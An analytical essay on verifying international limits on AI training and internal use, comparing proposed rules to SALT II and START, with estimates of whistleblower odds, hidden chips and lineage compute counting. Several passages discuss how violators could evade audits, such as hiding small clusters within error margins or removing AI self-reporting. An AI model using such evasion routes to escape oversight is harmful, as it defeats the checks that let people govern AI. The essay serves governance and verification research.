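In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, Brinton used a METR chart to estimate how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones. The average lead from late February to late September 2026 was about 5 points on a capability index. The chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, so the estimate leaves out any earlier use by a small team.

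### Waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes a legal limit on how quickly companies can use AI internally to build better AI (Amodei, 2026). Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait.

Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a 14-day wait of this kind, kept up throughout a period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Delaying one pre-training run by six weeks would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These forecasts are uncertain and compare a lasting rule with a single delay. Still, they suggest that limits on use could slow a company more than some limits on training, which would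 make the limits on use more tempting to break.

Checking a wait would be difficult. Auditors would have to account for all of a company's compute, separate internal from external work, and confirm that no internal job was running a restricted model, as Lifland explains in an earlier post. They would also have to check that the company wasn't using a public model, its own or a competitor's, to do the same research. Amodei's rule would be even harder to check because it bars only work that improves future models. A company could lawfully run the new model for other purposes, such as safety tests, so finding it on the chips would not prove a violation.

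### Why the draft treaty leaves most use free

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty restricts training but lets people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues explain that controls on inference "would require more invasive measures". A monitor may be able to recognise training from the pattern of computation, without knowing what the model is learning. But the monitor has to know what users asked a finished model and what it answered to tell whether it is doing dangerous work.

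The draft does restrict some uses indirectly. Its ban on certain AI research would presumably apply to research done by models, but enforcement would rely mainly on tracking human researchers.

Scher and colleagues thought this was enough because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing the development of superintelligence. That judgment was reasonable at the time, but METR's findings suggest that it no longer holds for the models inside Anthropic. Scher and colleagues had already warned that once a model could substantially automate AI development, a treaty would have to control inference as well as training, and that monitoring inference would become harder, perhaps impossible, as models improved. By their own reasoning, a treaty signed today would probably need the invasive controls they had hoped to avoid.

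### Military and intelligence use

Baker and colleagues list military limits among the rules a treaty might contain, such as restricting frontier models specialised for military purposes by limiting the use of weapons data. A rule on training data would not cover a general-purpose model that an army used without further training. Baker and colleagues also note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military tasks.

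Military purposes are hard to define and to observe. A model that finds a flaw in widely used software helps both people who want to fix it and those who want to exploit it. The Biological Weapons Convention had a similar difficulty because it allowed defensive research.

Scher and colleagues expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres. The draft therefore allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the treaty seem unfair. It could also leave checks weakest at the sites where secret use would be most valuable.

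### The case that use can be verified

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more optimistic, arguing that frontier AI development and deployment can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The best argument for this is that a large deployment needs many chips, leaves records of its work, and involves many people who might report a violation.

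Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify rules on deployments that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. The operator would declare its models and their outputs, and verifiers would rerun random samples, as they would for training. They could then check, for example, whether the operator tested a model for dangerous abilities before deploying it widely.

The number of potential whistleblowers can be large. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each person who knows about a violation independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is 94 per cent with 287 people and just under 10 per cent with ten.

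Employees of American AI companies talk to outsiders, as Mills's sources did. The draft treaty would encourage this by voiding confidentiality agreements that prevent staff from reporting violations and offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how low the reporting rate can be. Even if we count only 10,000 of its staff over the ten years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected, his defection gives a rate of 1 in 100,000 per person per year. At that rate, a project with 1,000 people has a 1 per cent chance of exposure in a year. Many Soviet employees probably didn't know the programme's real purpose, and they could not easily leave the country, so the rate would be higher in a more open society. A treaty that relied on whistleblowers would work much better in some countries than in others.

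### Mass use and small secret projects

Optimists about verification are largely right that mass use of a forbidden model would be hard to hide. A company serving millions of people with such a model would need large data centres, and its customers would know about the model. A government running a large disinformation operation could hide its staff more easily, but it would still need many chips, and its targets would see the output.

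The same argument fails for a small secret project. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as four household ovens, and the draft treaty doesn't require anyone to declare them. In a known data centre with 10,000 H100s, the 6 per cent error that Dean and Larsen hope auditors could achieve would be 600 chips, enough to run 37 copies of a very large model. A few carefully vetted people could run such a project, and they would be unlikely to report it.

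Baker and colleagues leave small-scale use out of their claims because checking it could mean intruding into smaller computer clusters and even people's own hardware, and because it is hard to distinguish a small violation from ordinary error using methods based on sampling and approximation. They see some advantage in this gap, because it limits government overreach, but they say it isn't clear that a frontier model has to be used at scale to be dangerous.

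They think only two of their six approaches might work for small-scale use: security features inside chips and devices that record the data passing between chips. These might confirm that a model's parameters remain encrypted everywhere except on monitored chips. Neither would help with a model that anyone can already download. The approaches that rely on people are unlikely to detect small-scale use because so few people take part in it.

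Automation will probably reduce the number of witnesses to large projects too. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require AI systems to report violations themselves. A violator could remove this behaviour, but the people who removed it could become whistleblowers.

A small project's value depends on its purpose. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 150 years. An intelligence agency might pay a great deal for one comparable result about an enemy's codes, though finding it could take far more than 16 chips. A secret project to improve AI would gain less from a few chips, because its researchers would need many more to run experiments.

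### Rating deployment scope

| Kind of use | Value to a violator | Observability | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass public use | High, mainly commercial | Very high | Permitted models that are nearly as good |
| Large-scale internal research | Very high | High for the number of chips, low for their purpose | Public models, more human researchers |
| Small military or intelligence use | High for particular tasks | Very low | Open models, more human analysts |

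In the simple model of cheating, a violator cheats most where the value of cheating is high relative to how easily others can observe it. For limits on use, that means internal research and small military projects. Breaking these limits also takes little preparation, since a violator can start as soon as it has a model. Better checks on training could therefore shift cheating from training to use within days. If the treaty didn't limit use, part of that shift would be lawful, because companies can get more from an existing model by giving it more computing time.

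Some violations would be accidental. During a waiting period, an engineer might ask the new model to fix a bug in code without knowing that a colleague would later use that code to train the model's successor. Small violations like this would probably be common even in companies trying to comply.

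## Rules that tie a hidden quantity to a visible one

Besides improving inspection, negotiators can protect a limit on something hidden, such as the warheads on a missile or the use of a model inside a company, by changing what the limit applies to. Arms control treaties did this with several kinds of rule, which AI negotiators could adapt, though each has a drawback.

### Count every version as the strongest one

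START I attributed a fixed number of warheads to each existing type of missile. For a new type, it used the highest number of warheads the missile had carried in a test, which a government could have kept low by testing with only a few. The treaty text, reproduced by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor, therefore set a minimum for many new missiles, equal to the number of the lightest tested warheads that would fit into 40 per cent of the throw-weight. A missile with a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and a lightest tested warhead of 150 kilograms would count as carrying at least five warheads (0.4 × 2,000 ÷ 150 = 5.3), even if its owner had tested it with three.

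An AI treaty could treat every copy and descendant of a model as having the capability of its strongest tested version. Every copy of Claude Fable 5.2 would then count as Claude Mythos 5.2, because the two differ only in their safeguards. Inspectors would no longer need to know which customers had which version.

EU law already contains a weaker rule of this kind. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most capable, much as START inferred warheads from throw-weight. The developer can contest this with test results, but must meet the extra obligations in the meantime. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers do not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption.

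An obvious drawback of these rules is that they overcount. A hospital's model, trained to answer only questions about X-rays, would face the same restrictions as a version built for cyber operations. START reduced this problem by letting governments declare lower warhead counts for some missiles, but the exception created another problem. In *Engineer Memoirs*, an American who took part in the talks recalls what he considered a Soviet ploy to count rail-mobile SS-24s as carrying five warheads instead of ten while keeping the spare warheads.

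A rule that counts by the strongest *tested* version also gives developers a reason not to test. This was less of a problem for missiles, because armed forces were unlikely to rely on a missile they had never flown with its full load, and foreign radars could watch the flight. An AI company can test a model in private or not test it at all. The rule would therefore need compulsory tests by outsiders, including tests with tools and after some further training. Even good tests would establish only a lower bound on what the model can do.

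### Forbid suspicious combinations

SALT II required the warhead on certain existing single-warhead missiles to weigh at least half the missile's throw-weight. On a missile that could deliver 1,000 kilograms, the warhead had to weigh at least 500. The aiming device took up part of the rest, so a second warhead of the same weight would not fit. Two lighter warheads might have fit, but a government would normally have flight-tested them first, and the other side could have noticed the tests.

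The half-weight rule could be enforced without finding a hidden second warhead, because it banned the spare capacity that would have made one useful. It compared two properties of the SS-25 itself, so it also avoided a weakness of the 5 per cent limit, which required a comparison with the less familiar SS-13. The White House still had to estimate both properties, and Moscow went on deploying the missile.

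An AI treaty could ban fast connections between large groups of chips in any data centre registered only for running finished models. The ban would make some very large models slower or more expensive to run, and it would do less to prevent reinforcement learning than to prevent pre-training.

A mismatch between two estimates of training compute would also be suspicious. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers calculate the figure once from the model's size and training data, and again from the number of chips, their speed and the time they ran. In a comparison of 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

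Suppose a developer declares a model with 20 billion parameters, trained on 5 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb puts the training compute at 6 × 20 billion × 5 trillion = 6 × 10²³ FLOP. But according to the records, 2,000 H100s ran for 30 days at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, or about 2 × 10²⁴ in total. That is more than three times what the declared model needed, and twice what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty allows for a new model.

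A mismatch may have an innocent explanation, such as failed experiments or a run that crashed and had to be restarted. It should therefore lead to an inspection and not count as a violation by itself. The SALT II rule could be stricter because missile designers knew the required ratio in advance and could plan for it.

### Make the hidden quantity readable

SALT II banned the encoding of telemetry only when it impeded verification, which left the two sides arguing about which data mattered. START avoided this argument by covering nearly all telemetry. With limited exceptions, each side had to broadcast its telemetry during test flights without encrypting or jamming it. Each side then had to give the other recordings and the information needed to interpret them. The exchange included acceleration data, which analysts need to calculate throw-weight. According to *Engineer Memoirs*, the Soviet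 Union had resisted the exchange, which the Americans considered critical for monitoring the treaty.

A treaty could likewise require AI developers to keep records of every large computing job in an agreed format, listing the chips, running time, model and data sources. Developers would also promise not to disguise one kind of work as another.

Under START, each side could check the telemetry it received from the other against its own recording, because missiles broadcast telemetry in flight. Inspectors of AI data centres couldn't make such a recording, because chips broadcast nothing useful, and the owner could give them false records. Inspectors could trust the owner's records only if they could check them against something independent, such as electricity use or the traffic on the cables between chips.

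Readable records may also expose secrets, and this problem has stopped agreements before. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union would accept three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. That August the two governments and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests lawful.

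Software may offer a better compromise than human inspectors. An article in Lawfare argues that all parties can examine a program in advance and confirm that it will record and transmit only what they have agreed, whereas nobody can make an inspector forget what he has seen. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated the idea by running jointly inspected code on private data from several organisations. This is good evidence that inspectors can get an answer without seeing the data behind it, but weaker evidence that the method would work between rivals, because a government could feed false data into the approved program.

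### Add up a model's whole lineage

SALT II's overall ceiling covered long-range missiles and bombers together. A lower ceiling, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives as 1,320, covered missiles with several warheads and bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Each side could choose its own mix, but more of one weapon meant fewer of another. When the United States deployed its 131st cruise-missile bomber in 1986, it would have stayed within this ceiling if it had first retired a missile. START applied the same principle to weight by limiting each side's total throw-weight to 3,600 metric tons, according to PNND's *START I Treaty*.

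When a single limit covers the total of several types of weapon, a government can't gain by moving an excess from one type to another, as long as the other side can count both. The AI equivalent is to add up all the computing used for a model and its ancestors, including post-training and generating training data.

The draft treaty's separate caps on new models and post-training runs show why this matters. Suppose successive runs do not count together, and a developer stays below the relevant cap each time:

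| Step | FLOP | Cap on this step | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the base model | 8.6 × 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| First post-training run | 0.9 × 10²³ | 10²³ | 9.5 × 10²³ |
| Second post-training run | 0.8 × 10²³ | 10²³ | 1.03 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating data for the second run | 0.74 × 10²³ | None | 1.10 × 10²⁴ |

The last row is based on a model with 37 billion active parameters generating a trillion tokens, at about two operations per parameter for each token. Every step is lawful, but the finished model has used 10 per cent more compute than the cap on new models allows. Ten more post-training runs of the same size would nearly double the total. Under a cap on the lineage, the developer would have had to stop during the second run.

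Lineage counting mainly prevents circumvention. If a developer hides the second run entirely, that run will also be missing from the total, so inspectors would still need to account for the chips.

### How the EU counts

The EU uses lineage counting for the company that first develops a model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that any later training by that company counts as part of the same model. The total includes the computing used to generate private training data, even data the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the computing for all 100 is counted.

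A company that modifies another company's model is normally treated as a new developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In the example above, the two post-training runs use 20 per cent of the base model's compute, or 28 per cent with the generated data, so an outside company could do all of this and stay below the threshold. Four runs of similar size would use about 40 per cent, but Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines do not settle whether successive modifications are counted together. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total in case they are.

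The one-third threshold is generous. By the estimate given earlier, DeepSeek turned V3 into the reasoning model R1 with about a quarter of the compute it had used to train V3, so an outside company could have made the same improvement without crossing the threshold. For a base model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, a third is 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the training compute at which the EU presumes a model is among the most capable.

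The European Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. That is reasonable for deciding who has to document a model and assess its risks. The threshold is only indicative, and the Commission's *General FAQ* says the guidelines are not legally binding. A treaty that limits capability would need a fixed total, because a large model can gain a great deal from a fraction of its original compute.

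### Overcounting and new definitions

Lineage counting can also disadvantage honest developers. If someone combines two models that each took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁴, although Erben and colleagues note that the combined model's capabilities do not grow in proportion. And if a large company's base model used 99.9 per cent of the allowance, a small company would have only 10²¹ FLOP left for adapting it.

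Exceptions would reduce the unfairness, but developers could design their training to qualify for them. The EU doesn't count compute used to generate data that is publicly available, so the developer in the example could subtract 7.4 × 10²² FLOP by publishing its generated text. The EU also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher in distillation. If a treaty counted the teacher's compute, a student of almost any leading model would exceed the cap, however small the student was. If the treaty left it out, developers could give a student much of a large model's ability with little additional compute. A compromise might be to presume that the student has its teacher's capability until tests show otherwise.

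START negotiators faced a similar difficulty in defining a new type of missile, one of the last issues they settled. According to *Engineer Memoirs*, the Soviet Union first refused to include throw-weight in the definition. In July 1991 Bush and Gorbachev agreed to include it, but to let a missile's throw-weight rise by up to 21 per cent before the missile counted as new. The treaty applied this test only if the length of the first stage also changed by at least 5 per cent, which tied the hidden quantity, throw-weight, to a visible one.

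SALT II allowed only one new type of ICBM, so the Soviet Union wanted the SS-25 to count as old. But under START, a new missile received its own warhead number, so a government could gain from having a modified missile count as new.

AI developers would face similar incentives. The draft treaty allows ten times as much compute for a new model as for post-training an old one, so a developer that reused part of an old model would want to call the result new. Under the EU guidelines, an outside company would prefer to call its work a modification. A single cap on a model's lineage makes the label matter much less, because the inherited compute counts either way.

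### Leave a margin below the danger

Negotiators can also accept that some cheating will go undetected and set the limit low enough that this cheating doesn't matter. The ABM Treaty's restrictions on large radars did something like this, since a government could break them and still be far from having a working nationwide defence.

Nuclear inspectors also plan around a threshold amount of material. *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay by Panda and James McKeon (2026), describes the International Atomic Energy Agency's core task as detecting the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in time. For plutonium, the agency sets that quantity at 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb.

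For AI, a simple formula shows how large the margin has to be:

limit = D ÷ (h × rᵗ)

The limit on training compute should be D ÷ (h × rᵗ), where D is the compute that would be dangerous with today's methods, h is the factor by which a violator might secretly exceed the limit, r is the yearly improvement in methods, and t is the number of years between reviews. Suppose D is 10²⁵ FLOP, a violator could double the permitted amount unnoticed, and methods improve threefold a year. With a review every two years, the limit should be 10²⁵ ÷ (2 × 9), or about 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP. With the two reviews a year that Erben and colleagues suggest for the EU, it could be 2.9 × 10²⁴, about five times higher. If methods improve tenfold a year, these limits fall to 5 × 10²² and 1.6 × 10²⁴. Frequent reviews are therefore most valuable when progress is fast, though each might require governments to agree to a lower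 limit.

The margin also has to cover honest errors. The EU allows developers' estimates to be off by up to 30 per cent. With that tolerance, the base model in the lineage example could actually have taken 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would put it over the cap before any post-training.

A low limit is easier to break secretly because it takes fewer chips, but breaking it is less dangerous. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 hidden H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days but take nearly four months to reach 10²⁵. If only the higher figure is dangerous, other governments have those extra months to find the cluster.

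The main difficulty is that nobody knows D. Scher and colleagues therefore favor a conservative limit, since one set too high could be catastrophic, but they accept that their agreement would give up some beneficial uses of AI. By contrast, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ so that regulators can concentrate on a manageable number of leading models. The two recommendations are compatible because a regulator can examine only so many models, while a treaty that bans dangerous models has to set its limit well below them.

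### What arms control specialists advise

Panda and McKeon warn against planning for the worst case, which uncertainty about a rival encourages. American planners, for example, never really stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. States would probably never sign an AI treaty that had to rule out every imaginable secret project. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) put more weight on inspection in *Trust but Quantify*, arguing that an agreement is only as strong as the ability to verify it. That goes too far if the limit has a generous margin, since the treaty can then tolerate small undetected violations.

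Baker would accept an incomplete system at first if the parties could quickly close its gaps. This approach suits lineage counting, because governments could start with large declared runs and add data generation once they agreed how to count it. It suits safety margins less well, because a limit set too high may allow a dangerous model that can't be recalled by changing the rules later.

Panda and McKeon also call definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)", and SALT II supports them. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT II Text* has agreed statements and common understandings beneath the treaty's articles, and the first of these was needed to explain what counted as an ICBM launcher. An AI treaty would need similar statements on what counts as one model, one run or one descendant.

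Panda and McKeon write that the main obstacles to robust verification in nuclear arms control have been political, and they expect the same for AI. They still advise experts to prepare the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and propose an exchange between verification experts. *Verification for International AI Governance* similarly finds that research done soon could make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to security.

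Nuclear testing is an encouraging precedent. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the Americans could only estimate the size of Soviet tests from a distance. In 1985 the White House called several of those tests a "likely violation". In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The two governments then agreed on new rules for measuring explosions, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.
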